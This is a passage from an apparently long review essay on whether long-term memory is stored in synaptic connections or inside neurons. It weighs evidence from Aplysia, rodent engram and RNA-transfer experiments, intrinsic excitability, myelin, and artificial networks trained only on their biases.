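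In *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression* (2014), Chen, Cai and colleagues first looked at what happens to the synapses when a drug erases this change. Five pulses of serotonin raised the number of swellings on the sensory neuron where it contacts the motor neuron to about 180% of its starting level. A day later, the researchers gave some dishes one more pulse as a reminder, followed by anisomycin, which stops cells from making proteins. By the next day, the number had fallen to 124%, which was not reliably different from the level in untreated dishes.

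The neurons had lost 68% of the new swellings and 56% of the original ones, and had grown others, so the total was back near its starting level but the arrangement was different. Chen and colleagues concluded that the memory cannot depend on particular synapses. But in the dish, every contact joins the same two neurons. A connectome that gave the total strength of their connection would show both the training and its reversal, whichever contacts the neurons kept.

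The experiments on whole animals are harder to reconcile with storage in synapses. Eleven slugs received five bouts of shocks, and two days later they withdrew their siphons for 54 seconds on average. After a reminder and anisomycin, this fell to 5 seconds. The slugs then received three more bouts, too few to sensitize an untrained slug. The next day they withdrew their siphons for 57 seconds, so something from the first training had survived. The result was similar when the researchers suppressed the sensitization with chelerythrine, which blocks the slug's version of PKMζ, the enzyme that helps to maintain strengthened synapses in mice.

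Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The memory may have been intact all along, with synapses needed only to express it. Or the treatment may have destroyed the memory but left a "primer", a change that makes the slug easier to sensitize again. One of their own experiments shows that a general readiness to learn, such as a primer, could produce the same behaviour as an intact memory. They gave untrained slugs trichostatin A, a drug that affects how tightly the cell packs its DNA, and then three bouts of shocks. These slugs became fully sensitized, though they had no earlier memory to recover.

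The whole-animal experiments also did not measure synapses. The researchers inferred that the synaptic change had gone because the same treatments had reversed it in dishes. The evidence from dishes is fairly solid. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* cites three independent experiments, from different laboratories, in which blocking protein production after a reminder returned the connection to its original strength. The paper interprets this as the erasure of a subset of "memory synapses". But a slug's reflex also depends on neurons that were not tested in dishes, and some of their synapses may have kept a trace of the memory.

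A follow-up, *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation in the consolidation and maintenance* (Pearce, Cai and colleagues, 2017), tested whether DNA methylation could be what survives. Methylation attaches small chemical marks to DNA that can turn genes down for a long time. Blocking the enzyme that adds the marks eliminated the established memory. When the researchers blocked it during or shortly after training, three later bouts of shocks could no longer create the memory. So the memory depends on methylation, but possibly because the neuron needs certain genes switched on or off to maintain its synapses.

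Forgotten memories also return quickly without any drug. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* showed this with a reminder, given a week after training, that has no long-term effect on an untrained slug. More recently, *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* found that most of the changes in gene activity that learning causes in *Aplysia* fade before the slug has completely forgotten. This is evidence against the idea that the memory consists of continuing changes in gene activity. But a mark on the DNA could still persist without much effect on which genes are active at the time.

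### Sensitization passed on by RNA

The same laboratory, led by David Glanzman, then tried to transfer the memory from one animal to another. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues gave slugs two days of shocks and extracted RNA from their nervous systems. RNA carries copies of genetic instructions around the cell, and some kinds also control which genes the cell uses. The researchers injected this RNA into seven untrained slugs and RNA from unshocked slugs into seven others. A day later, the slugs given RNA from shocked animals withdrew their siphons for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for the others. The person timing the responses did not know which treatment each slug had received.

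Blocking DNA methylation just after the injection prevented the effect. Seven slugs given the blocking drug withdrew for 1.4 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for slugs not given it, though there were only three of those. When added to neurons in dishes, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons fire more readily but not motor neurons, as real sensitization does. The RNA did not significantly change the average strength of synapses, although 5 of 32 synapses became much stronger and none did in the comparison groups.

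*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) called this the strongest challenge so far to the view that synapses store memories. It shows that a change can pass between animals without any synapses being transferred. But sensitization has very little content. The slug learns only to react more strongly, not what to fear or when to expect it, and RNA that made sensory neurons more excitable would produce much of that effect. Bédécarrats and colleagues injected the RNA into the body cavity, so it had no obvious way to target particular synapses. They suggest that it may cause changes across a whole cell more reliably than at particular synapses.

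Earlier claims of this kind are a reason for caution. From the late 1950s, James McConnell and others reported that flatworms trained to avoid a light still avoided it after losing and regrowing their heads, and that untrained worms acquired the avoidance by eating trained ones. In 1965, four laboratories reported memory transfer between rodents. Hundreds of rodent studies followed, but only about half of those in a 1971 tally had positive results. Critics pointed to poor controls for stress and arousal, among other problems, and most neuroscientists abandoned the idea.

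Gershman thinks the flatworm work was dismissed too quickly. By his count, only one published attempt to replicate the transfer between flatworms failed, and a 1966 study included control worms that received the same lights and shocks unpaired. Bédécarrats and colleagues, however, cite numerous failures, some of them in flatworms, even though they had reason to defend the early work. Gershman also points to a 2021 study in which roundworms learned to avoid a harmful bacterium and passed the avoidance on through a small RNA. This lesson is more specific than sensitization, but the worms still only switched from approaching one kind of bacterium to avoiding it.

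### Recall without strengthened synapses

The slug experiments concern a simple reflex, whereas Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015) studied fear memories in rodents. According to Gershman, they used drugs that block protein production to prevent synapses on engram cells in the hippocampus from strengthening after training. The animals afterwards appeared not to remember that a place was dangerous, but they showed fear when the researchers activated the engram cells directly with light. The same thing happened with fear of a tone and engram cells in the amygdala.

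Earlier experiments, described in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, had already shown that such stimulation can trigger recall in untreated animals. Surprisingly, it also worked without the synaptic strengthening that normally accompanies a lasting memory. If the strengthened synapses were the memory, there should have been nothing left to recall.

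The memory could still have been in connections. Light makes the engram cells fire without input from other neurons, so it would work even if the only thing missing were the strong synapses through which the sight of the place normally activates those cells. The link from the engram cells to fear had to survive, but it may have depended on which neurons they connected to or on synapses elsewhere that the drug had not affected. The researchers also supplied information that the animal could no longer use, by labeling the cells that were active during training.

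Ryan himself later proposed a synaptic explanation. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) summarises a paper in which Ryan and Paul Frankland argue that learning strengthens synapses between cells that were active together, and that these ensembles store memories. They argue that forgetting weakens the synapses, making the ensemble harder to reach. Their account allows a memory to exist even when it can't be retrieved, but doesn't require a code inside the cell.

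The drugs also complicate the evidence. Gershman notes that they can also kill cells, interfere with chemical signalling and even increase protein production, and that stimulants such as caffeine can reduce the amnesia without restoring protein production. These findings weaken the older claim that the drugs erase memories by blocking synaptic change. They also make the recovery weaker evidence for storage inside the cell, because some of the amnesia may have been a temporary problem with recall.

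### Can a synapse store a number?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel makes a more general argument. He thinks brains store facts, including quantities such as durations and distances, and must store them in a form that other parts of the brain can read and use in calculations. The strength of a synapse seems unsuited to this. A synapse may be stronger because training used a shorter delay or because it used more repetitions, so the delay cannot be worked out from the strength alone.

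Animals seem to calculate with durations. In a 1995 experiment, animals learned to expect an outcome five seconds after a cue ended. The researchers then presented that cue followed by a second one, without the outcome. The animals responded more strongly to the second cue, even though only the first had ever been followed by the outcome. If they had merely linked things that occurred together, they should have responded more strongly to the first. The result makes sense if they had learned when the outcome was due and worked out that the second cue came closer to it.

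Gallistel is right that one synaptic strength cannot do this, but a network can store a number in many strengths together. For example, ten units might fire one after another, a tenth of a second apart, when a tone sounds. Strengthening only the fourth unit's connection to an output stores a delay of 0.4 seconds, because the output will then fire 0.4 seconds after the next tone. The number is encoded by which connection is strong. Other units can receive the result as activity and combine it with other quantities.

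A language model does something similar on a much larger scale. Training changes only its weights, yet the model can give the years a war began and ended and calculate how long it lasted. No single weight contains either year. Together, the weights turn a question into activity that represents the years, and later parts of the network calculate with that activity. So weights can store facts in a form that the system can retrieve and use in calculations.

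This refutes the claim that connection strengths could not store such facts, but it doesn't show that animals store them that way. Gershman makes a narrower complaint. He thinks existing models of synaptic memory have not explained how animals store times and places for long periods and use them flexibly. In one family of models, for example, a rat learns a route because the locations its neurons represent shift towards the goal, but learning a second goal soon overwrites the first. A later model avoids this by letting the goal alter the neurons' responses, but doesn't explain where the brain stores the memory of the goal.

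He also cites learning over delays far too long for the usual rules of synaptic change, which require two neurons to fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Rats will avoid a drink that they tasted once if they become sick as much as 12 hours later. This is a problem for theories of how synapses learn, but it is weaker evidence about where the memory ends up, since a temporary chemical trace could last through the delay and then direct a change at a synapse. Researchers have found a trace of this kind for delays of up to three hours, in the part of the cortex that deals with taste.

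Gallistel favors the idea that memories are stored in a molecule such as RNA or DNA. Adding one letter to an RNA strand uses one molecule of ATP, which cells use for energy, and can store two bits. Changing a synapse takes about 10,000 times as much energy and, on one estimate, stores only four or five bits. But this leaves out the energy needed to choose the right letter and retrieve the information. It also compares a molecule that would only store information with a synapse that must transmit signals as well.

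### Trettenbrein's objections and a reply

In 2016 Patrick Trettenbrein used Gallistel's work to argue against the synaptic theory. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, divide his argument into six objections: synapses may not be the only place where memories are stored; the theory fits badly with cognitive and philosophical accounts of memory; memories outlast synapses and their proteins; experiments on spatial training suggest that learning and memory are separate; known mechanisms cannot explain what an animal learns in a single trial; and molecules inside the cell may store memories. Trettenbrein favours a molecular mechanism but does not propose a particular one.

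Langille and Brown agree with the first point. They say that no single synapse holds a memory, and that forming a memory takes changes within neurons as well as between them. They place the memory in a set of neurons that have become connected through experience. They answer the objection from cognitive science by saying that many molecules take part in memory, but that their effects appear at the synapse.

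To explain how memories survive the loss of synapses and proteins, defenders of synaptic memory point to the enzyme PKMζ and to the spread of a memory over many connections. Gershman thinks theories of synaptic memory can probably account for ordinary turnover, but not for the drastic changes that some animals' brains go through. Fruit flies that learn to avoid a smell as larvae still avoid it as adults, even though metamorphosis dismantles synapses they needed to learn it. Hibernating ground squirrels lose 50–65% of their synapses and regain them within two hours of waking.

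The squirrels are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they keep a substantial share of their synapses and studies of their memory have had mixed results. The flies are harder to explain, although their memory could have been stored in connections that survived. Langille and Brown suggest that during upheavals like these, lasting marks on DNA may help memories persist "in some capacity" after synapses have gone. They defend the importance of synapses but don't make the strict claim, because they allow for learned changes inside neurons. They don't say how much information these changes hold.

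### How much could a neuron hold?

A rough calculation shows that neurons have plenty of room for a large store, so lack of space doesn't rule out memories being stored inside them. At an estimated 4.7 bits per synapse, based on measured differences in synapse size, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. Matching that total would take about 5,500 bits in each of the brain's 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

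An RNA strand could hold the average neuron's share of synaptic capacity, about 5,500 bits, in about 2,750 letters at two bits each. DNA methylation could hold far more. Each site can be marked or unmarked, so it can store one bit, and Gershman puts the number of sites in the human genome in the millions. One million sites could hold a million bits, about 180 times the average neuron's share of synaptic capacity.

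The gap is smaller for some neurons. At the same 4.7 bits per synapse, a Purkinje cell with 200,000 inputs would hold about 940,000 bits in its synapses, nearly as many as a million methylation sites could hold. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the higher estimate, the average neuron's share would rise to 55,000 bits, still far below a million. On any of these figures, a memory store inside the cell can't be ruled out for lack of capacity.

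The capacity of methylation to store information doesn't show that neurons use it to store memories. Methylation affects which genes a cell uses, so a neuron that freely changed its methylation to record events would also risk changing which proteins it makes. The changes that researchers have linked to learning look much more limited. In one study that Gershman cites, the calcineurin gene was still methylated in the rodent cortex 30 days after fear conditioning, and blocking methylation at that point weakened the memory. The memory seems to need this lasting change, but the change could be a single adjustment to a cell's chemistry rather than a record of where the shock happened.

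A neuron that held a large store of memories would also need to write, read and use them. Writing would require activity at some of its thousands of synapses to alter particular letters or marks and leave the rest alone. Colaço and Najenson, in *Where memory resides*, note that DNA is very stable but that cells modify it too slowly to keep up with behaviour. The neuron would also have to read the letters or marks quickly enough to be useful, and then affect the right connections. Chen and colleagues raise this last difficulty against their own proposal. They ask how, after a synapse in a mammal's brain disappears, marks in the nucleus could make a replacement grow between the correct two neurons out of thousands of possible partners.

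The Purkinje cell has to produce its pause within a fraction of a second, so it probably doesn't read its DNA each time. The pause depends on a receptor, which suggests a faster mechanism in or near the cell's membrane. The strongest evidence that a neuron can store a learned number therefore provides little support for the idea that memories are stored in the nucleus.

Supporters of molecular memory also appeal to evolution. Single-celled organisms have no synapses, yet some seem to learn. In a 1979 experiment, *Paramecium* learned to respond to a vibration that had accompanied an electric current, and retained the response for 24 hours. If cells could store memories before brains evolved, animals might have inherited the mechanism. Colaço and Najenson reply that an animal can inherit the molecules without using them to store memories.

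### Gershman's division of labour

Gershman has worked out one way a molecular store could be written, read and used. His theory gives synapses a different role rather than replacing them. It holds that the brain needs two models. Molecules inside neurons store a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce what the senses detect, and synapses store an inference model, which quickly guesses those causes from the evidence. Someone can know the rules of chess but play badly, and Gershman suggests that synaptic change supplies the missing skill.

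The theory has a mathematical form. Let x stand for the observations, z for their hidden causes and θ for the parameters that say how causes produce observations. The generative model is the joint probability p(x, z, θ). Calculating the causes from it exactly is usually far too much work, so the brain uses an approximation, q(z, θ | x). The quantity it tries to reduce is called free energy:

F = E[log q(z, θ | x) − log p(x, z, θ)]

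Here E means an average over guesses drawn from q. Free energy, F, equals the mismatch between q and the exact answer, minus log p(x). Since log p(x) does not depend on q, changing q to lower F brings q closer to the exact answer.

Gershman then assigns the parameters to parts of the cell. Synaptic strengths and firing thresholds determine how a neuron responds to its inputs, so he assigns them to the inference model. Marks on DNA, or on the histone proteins that package it, control which RNA molecules the neuron makes, and in his proposal these molecules represent possible values of θ. When signals arrive, the neuron uses its RNA to compute the probability of the combination of inputs and causes. The rules that adjust its synapses and its marks both use this probability. The molecular store would thus help to train the synapses, which would explain why synapses change during learning even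 if they don't store the facts.

If Gershman is right, the moderate claim is false, because a person's factual knowledge is mostly stored inside cells. He thinks it extremely unlikely that synapses are the long-term store for facts about things like space, time and number. The experiments don't justify that much confidence. Storing the delay in a Purkinje cell takes only about six bits, sensitization might need only one, and Ryan's results are compatible with memories being stored in connections. The mechanism is also largely conjecture. Gershman suggests that signals might bind to RNA and that a specialised molecule might read off the probability, but he doesn't identify the molecule, and he describes the theory as a sketch.

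He does not propose a test either, but his theory suggests some. If molecules store a learned delay, animals trained on a short delay should differ in some molecule from animals trained on a long one. Changing that molecule, without further training or changes to synaptic strengths, should make an animal blink at the other delay. Removing it should make the animal forget the delay even if its synapses are intact. Researchers could also train one group of donors on each delay, transfer their RNA to untrained recipients, and see whether the recipients blink at their own donors' delay. General excitability could make recipients blink more readily, but it could not explain a match between their timing and their donors'.

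## Other learned changes in neurons, synapses and myelin, and how much they can do

Learning also changes neurons in ways that are easier to measure than a molecular code. After training, for example, some neurons fire more readily and some axons gain new insulation. A connectome omits these changes, so they count against the strict claim. Whether the moderate claim holds depends on how much information they can store.

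### How easily a neuron fires

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold. Ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through the membrane, determine how much input this takes. Some potassium channels open after a neuron fires and pull its voltage down for a while. If fewer of them open, the neuron recovers sooner and the same input makes it fire more. Neurons adjust their excitability by inserting, removing or modifying channels, as *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* explains. Neuroscientists call a lasting adjustment intrinsic plasticity.

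*Toward a Neurocentric View of Learning* (Titley, Brunel and Hansel, 2017) reviews evidence that learning changes how readily neurons fire. In one set of experiments, researchers trained rabbits to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air. At least a day later, they cut slices from the hippocampus and recorded from single neurons. Neurons from the trained rabbits fired more readily than those from untrained rabbits, and their voltage dropped less after firing. Rabbits that had gone through a control procedure without learning the association showed no such change.

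In the cortex of anaesthetised rats, repeated stimulation shifted the firing threshold itself up or down by only 1–2 millivolts, which suggests a total range of about 4 millivolts. Neurons of the same type rest about 21 millivolts below threshold, and touching the whisker they respond to most raises their voltage by only 5 millivolts. A 2-millivolt shift would therefore matter mainly when several inputs arrive together and bring the neuron close to firing.

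How long a learned increase in excitability lasts depends on the type of neuron. Hansel and Yuste (2024), in *Neural ensembles*, cite a study of fear conditioning in which the extra excitability of engram cells in one part of the hippocampus faded within two hours. In another part, after eyeblink training, it began to decline after three days, yet the rabbits still blinked at the signal 180 days later, so those neurons' excitability cannot have been the lasting store of the memory. Purkinje cells were still more excitable a month after training, but their role in eyeblink learning remains debated, according to Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*.

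### The neurocentric proposal

Titley and colleagues propose treating the whole neuron, not only the synapse, as a unit of memory. They suggest that synaptic changes determine which inputs a neuron responds to, while intrinsic plasticity determines how strongly it responds and so whether it takes part in an engram. These changes can happen at different times. Earlier experience might build the connections, and a new event might then recruit the neuron by making it more excitable, without changing any synapse.

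One argument for this is that intrinsic plasticity can be faster than synaptic plasticity. Strengthening synapses in brain slices usually takes minutes of stimulation, and the quickest methods take 15–20 seconds, but Purkinje cells become more excitable after 3 seconds. Intrinsic plasticity might therefore help to explain how animals learn from a single experience, which critics say the synaptic theory cannot explain.

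Titley and colleagues also draw on the experiment by Tomás Ryan's group in which a drug prevented synapses on engram cells from strengthening. They point out that the treated mice still showed some fear when they returned to the place where they had been shocked, although much less than untreated mice. The excitability of the treated mice's engram cells had risen by more than 30%. This fits the proposal, though synapses elsewhere in the circuit could also explain the remaining fear.

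Hansel and Yuste took slices of mouse visual cortex and made neurons fire together, using a procedure that creates lasting groups of co-active neurons in living animals. To their surprise, the synapses between those neurons weakened at first and later recovered to slightly above their starting strength, whereas the textbook theory predicts that they strengthen. No new connections appeared, but the neurons became much more excitable. Hansel and Yuste compare this to an iceberg rising out of the water, because connections that had been too weak to make the next neuron fire became strong enough once its threshold fell. Slices do not learn, so the experiment shows how such a group could form but not how a memory forms.

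Showing that learning needs intrinsic plasticity is harder. Blocking an ion channel usually affects synaptic plasticity too, and changes how the neuron fires before any training. In 2017 Titley and colleagues wrote that nobody had separated these effects. *Intrinsic and synaptic determinants of receptive field plasticity in Purkinje cells* comes closer, using mice that lack the potassium channel SK2. These mice are poor at eyeblink learning even though their synaptic plasticity is intact. However, their Purkinje cells may also be unusual before training, which could impair learning for other reasons.

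Even if the proposal is right, most of the content of a memory stays in the connections. A simple model shows why. Suppose a neuron receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on through synapses of strength w₁, w₂ and so on, and fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > T

where T is its threshold. Halving T has exactly the same effect as doubling every w. The neuron becomes more responsive to everything, but it cannot learn to prefer one input to another this way. Titley and colleagues note this equivalence themselves. It breaks down for neurons whose output is a graded firing rate, or whose response depends on whether they were already active, and in those cases changing the neuron's own properties can do things that rescaling its synapses cannot.

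### How long a neuron keeps responding

Neurons also differ in how quickly their response to an input fades, which modellers describe with a time constant. Some neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus, can keep firing after their input stops. This could help an animal connect a signal with an event that follows after a short gap. *Persistent firing in LEC III neurons is differentially modulated by learning* reports that learning increased a brief rise in voltage that follows firing and reduced the drop that normally opposes it, both of which favour longer firing.

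This is evidence that learning changes how long a neuron stays active, but much weaker evidence that each neuron stores its own precise duration. The learned delay in a Purkinje cell is a better candidate for a precise stored duration. The drop in voltage also shrank in the hippocampal neurons whose extra excitability faded within days, so the longer firing in the entorhinal cortex may be temporary too.

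### Branches that become more responsive

Ion channels are spread over the whole neuron, so a dendritic branch can become more excitable without the rest of the cell changing. Inputs that arrive on one branch at the same time can set off a dendritic spike, a large electrical event that makes the neuron much more likely to fire than the same inputs would separately. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* reports that when synapses in the hippocampus strengthen, the dendrite around them also becomes more excitable. Changes in the number and position of ion channels are one cause.

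More excitable dendritic branches may help the brain link memories. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues, 2025) studied mice that formed memories of two places within a short time. According to the review *The dendritic engram*, the researchers developed tools to target only recently active stretches of dendrite. Linked memories activated overlapping sets of dendrites, and the synapses involved clustered on them. Neither happened with unlinked memories. A computer model reproduced the linking only when learning made dendrites more excitable.

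The link forms only between memories made close together in time, which suggests that the extra excitability soon fades. If so, its main lasting effect is on where new synapses grow or strengthen, and a map that locates each synapse on its dendrite would show that.

### Myelin and the speed of signals

Cells called oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, which makes signals travel faster. Myelin could therefore affect whether signals from different neurons arrive close enough together to make another neuron fire. The adult brain keeps producing oligodendrocytes, and active axons are more likely to gain myelin than less active ones. Experience can also change the length and thickness of myelin sheaths, as *Oligodendrocyte dynamics dictate cognitive performance outcomes of working memory training in mice* notes.

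*From synapse to sheath* describes experiments in which mice learned to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Training sped up the production of oligodendrocytes. When researchers deleted a gene that these cells need in order to mature, the mice had trouble learning to use the wheel but could still run normally. Within two weeks of learning a motor skill, some existing myelin sheaths retract and the gaps between sheaths lengthen. New sheaths then form on axons that have recently become active.

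Changes in myelin can outlast training by weeks. *Myelin dysfunction in aging and brain disorders* reports that mice had more myelinated axons in the front of the cortex 30 days after fear conditioning. Mice that could not make new myelin remembered the fear soon after training but remembered it poorly when tested much later. *Oligodendroglia are emerging players in several forms of learning and memory* reports that brain scans have also found changes in people's white matter, which is largely myelinated axons, days or weeks after they learned a skill.

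These experiments show that some learning needs new myelin, but they do not show that conduction delays store what the animal learned. Deleting the gene removes everything new oligodendrocytes do, and these cells also feed axons and keep them intact (*Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity* lists these functions). A better test would change the conduction speed of particular axons and check whether the animal's timing changed to match.

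Electron microscopes show myelin clearly, and the 2005 paper that proposed the word "connectome" already had an entry for how long a signal takes to cross each connection. Researchers could add these delays to a map of connections much more easily than ion channels.

### Receptors for modulators

Neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators that adjust how other neurons work. They release one of these, acetylcholine, when an animal pays attention. Hansel and Yuste describe recordings from the mouse cortex in which researchers stimulated neurons electrically, activated their acetylcholine receptors with a drug, or did both. Only the combination significantly lowered the neurons' firing threshold, probably because acetylcholine receptors can inhibit SK channels.

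A neuron with more of these receptors would presumably react more strongly to the same amount of acetylcholine. If learning changed the number of receptors, that number would be another learned setting for each neuron. The experiment did not test whether learning changes it. The receptors helped trigger a change in the threshold, and the result would be the same if their number never changed.

### Hidden states of a synapse

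Two synapses can be equally strong now but differ in how easily they will change, and a map of their current strengths would not show that difference. Metaplasticity is a change in how easily synapses change. The proteins PKMζ and KIBRA could provide one mechanism. A synapse where they had formed a stable cluster might stay strong for weeks, while an equally strong synapse without the cluster weakened. In mice, a four-week-old memory still depended on the two proteins, so such a state could last at least that long.

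The trace of fear that survived the slow flashes in Nabavi's rats may have been another hidden state, or an ordinary difference in strength between individual synapses.

How easily a synapse changes depends partly on properties of its neuron, so one such property can affect thousands of synapses. For example, reducing SK channels makes synapses easier to strengthen in pyramidal cells and harder to strengthen in Purkinje cells. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes work published in 2025 by William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama, who watched individual synapses in mice during learning. Synapses in different parts of the same neuron followed different rules for when to strengthen or weaken. If location determines the rule, researchers could read it from a map of where each synapse sits, without an extra learned number.

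Hidden states that affect only future learning also have a counterpart in AI. Programs that train language models commonly keep two running averages for each weight, which help determine how far to adjust it next. People don't count these averages among the finished model's parameters, because the model doesn't use them to answer questions. By the same standard, a hidden state that only makes a synapse harder to change would not count as part of what a person knows, even though it protects that knowledge.

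### How many numbers these settings add

A rough count requires assuming how many settings each neuron can learn. Ten seems generous for the neuron as a whole. *Learning intrinsic excitability in medium spiny neurons* (Scheler, Kumar and Santamaria, 2014) showed, in a model of neurons from the striatum, that changing individual ion channels within realistic limits gives neurons significantly different responses to the same input. A neuron has several kinds of channel, so one setting would be too few. The table compares the totals with the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, assuming 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

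| Learned setting | Assumption | Total | Compared with synaptic strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, time constants, receptors | 10 per neuron | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | about 1% |
| Responsiveness of branches | 50 branches per neuron, 1 each | 4.3 × 10¹² | about 4% |
| Myelin | 100 stretches per neuron, 1 each | 8.6 × 10¹² | about 9% |
| Hidden synaptic state | 1 per synapse | 10¹⁴ | 100% |

The figure for myelin is probably much too high, since many axons have none. Even so, the first three rows together add only about 14%, or 1.4% if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. That makes little difference to an argument about a hundredfold gap between brains and models.

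These totals also assume that every number is independent. Mishra and Narayanan (2021) argue in *Stable continual learning through structured multiscale plasticity manifolds* that the parts of a neuron change together in a limited number of combinations. If one setting predicts several others, the ten settings hold less information than ten independent numbers would.

A neuron's firing threshold probably doesn't store much more information than a synapse. If a neuron could keep its threshold accurate to a quarter of a millivolt within a range of 4 millivolts, the threshold would have 16 distinguishable levels, or 4 bits. A synapse is estimated to store 4.7 bits.

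Only hidden synaptic states could change the total a great deal, because their number grows with the number of synapses. If each synapse stored two extra independent numbers, the total would triple. It would then be wrong to count each synapse as one parameter, though the information would still be at the synapse. The evidence so far is for states that protect a synapse's strength or make it easier to change, and such states may be closely tied to the strength itself.

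### Networks that learn without changing their weights

A small share of the numbers could still have a large effect. Researchers have tested this in artificial networks by fixing every weight at a random value and training only a few numbers per unit. The two main experiments, from 2020 and 2024, used networks that are small by current standards.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only two numbers for each feature detected by each layer of networks that classify images. A step called batch normalisation puts the feature on a common scale, then multiplies it by the first number and adds the second. The first number resembles a neuron's gain, which is how steeply its firing rises with its input, and the second resembles its threshold.

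A network with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters was trained to sort pictures into ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. It reached 93.3% when every parameter was trained, and 69.5% when only the 8,300 normalisation parameters, 0.48% of the total, were trained. An 866-layer network reached 82% with only its normalisation parameters trained. On ImageNet, a harder test with a thousand categories, a 200-layer network trained the same way put the right answer among its top five guesses 32% of the time.

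The position of these numbers mattered as well as how many there were. When the researchers trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead, accuracy on the ten-category test was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. They had to train 8 to 16 weights per feature to match the two normalisation numbers, so each normalisation number was equivalent to about four to eight individual weights in these networks. If the same were true of brains, ten settings per neuron would be equivalent to about 3–7% of the synaptic strengths instead of 1%.

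Much of the improvement came from switching features off. Between a quarter and a third of the multipliers ended up so close to zero that setting them to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy. The network started with many random features, and training kept the useful ones.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, went further and trained only the biases, one per unit. They also proved that this is enough in principle. Their network has a single layer of m hidden units and computes

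y(x) = A₁φ(B₁x + b₁) + … + Aₘφ(Bₘx + bₘ)

Here x is the input, the A's and B's are fixed random weights, and the b's are the learned biases. The function φ is zero whenever its input is low enough. The theorem states that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any desired accuracy, a wide enough random network will almost certainly have biases that make it approximate the function that well.

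The proof starts from the fact that an ordinary trained network can approximate the function. If you generate enough random units, some of them will by chance have nearly the same weights as the units of that trained network. You can then set the biases of all the other units so low that they never become active, which leaves a near copy of the trained network.

Finding those copies by chance takes a very wide network. If a unit has five parameters and each must land in the right tenth of its range, only one random unit in 100,000 will match. With hundreds of inputs per unit, the number of random units required becomes impractically large. Williams and colleagues say their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude, because in practice a network can use random units that are not close copies of anything.

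In the main experiment, a network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven tasks, each of which involved sorting small grey images into ten classes, such as items of clothing or handwritten characters from different scripts. The random weights were the same for every task and only the biases changed. The network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and was significantly worse only on one set of Japanese characters. Training adjusted 32,000 biases per task, compared with about 25 million parameters in the fully trained network.

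Learned biases can also produce behaviour that unfolds over time. In networks whose units feed back to one another, a bias changes how sensitive a unit is to its inputs, which alters the effective strength of connections whose weights stay fixed. Such networks learned to generate a regular wave with a set period without any training of their units' time constants. One with 1,024 units learned to move a simulated arm to six targets and did reasonably well on new ones, but it took about 10,000 rounds of training. A network with all its parameters trained, and the same number of trained parameters, took about 1,000.

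Networks of a fixed size that learned only thresholds could not learn one type of oscillation if their random initial weights were too weak, while fully trained networks learned it regardless. A brain that relied on learned thresholds would similarly need inherited connections that already offered something useful to select from.

### Why selecting a function is not the same as storing facts

Williams and colleagues' theorem assumes the network can be as large as the task requires, so it doesn't show that biases can store anything that weights can in a network of fixed size. In such a network, 32,000 biases with 4 bits each can select among at most 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰ functions, so they can hold at most 128,000 bits. If an unrelated fact takes 20 bits, that is at most 6,400 facts. At the same precision, 25 million weights could hold about 5 million facts.

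Learning to classify images takes far less storage than this because the images in a class have a lot in common, so a short rule can cover thousands of them. A list of telephone numbers has no such rule, so each number has to be stored separately. This is why a few learned parameters can make a network much better at a task but cannot give it a large vocabulary or a detailed knowledge of history. Engineers use this difference when they adapt a trained language model to a new task by adjusting only its biases. The weights already hold most of what the model needs, and the biases change how it uses them.

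Ten settings in every neuron of the brain, at 4 bits each, could hold about 3.4 × 10¹² bits. This is under 1% of the synaptic total, but it could in principle include many facts. The limit on bits therefore does not by itself determine how much these settings can do.

The bigger difficulty is that each neuron has only one threshold but takes part in many memories, so changing the threshold to store one fact would also affect other memories. Williams and colleagues avoided this by loading a different set of biases for each of seven tasks, but those sets had to be stored outside the network. In a brain, another region could supply them as steady input, which modellers often use biases to represent. The strengths of synapses in or from that region would largely determine the input, so a learned bias in a model can correspond to a synaptic memory in a brain.

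Excitability matters more for the recovery claim than for the count. A complete map of the weights in Williams and colleagues' network would look the same after all seven tasks, because everything it had learned was in the biases. Brains are probably less extreme, since learning clearly changes their synapses. But Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Washington, thinks that the excitability of neurons holds part of memory and that a connectome would not show it (Knowing Neurons, *Uploading the Brain*, 2018). To capture that part, researchers would have to measure each neuron's ion channels as well as its connections.

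## What simulations built from wiring diagrams can and cannot reproduce

The most direct test of the recovery claim is to build a simulation from an animal's wiring diagram and see whether it behaves like the animal. Researchers have tried this with worms and flies, and on a smaller scale with mice.

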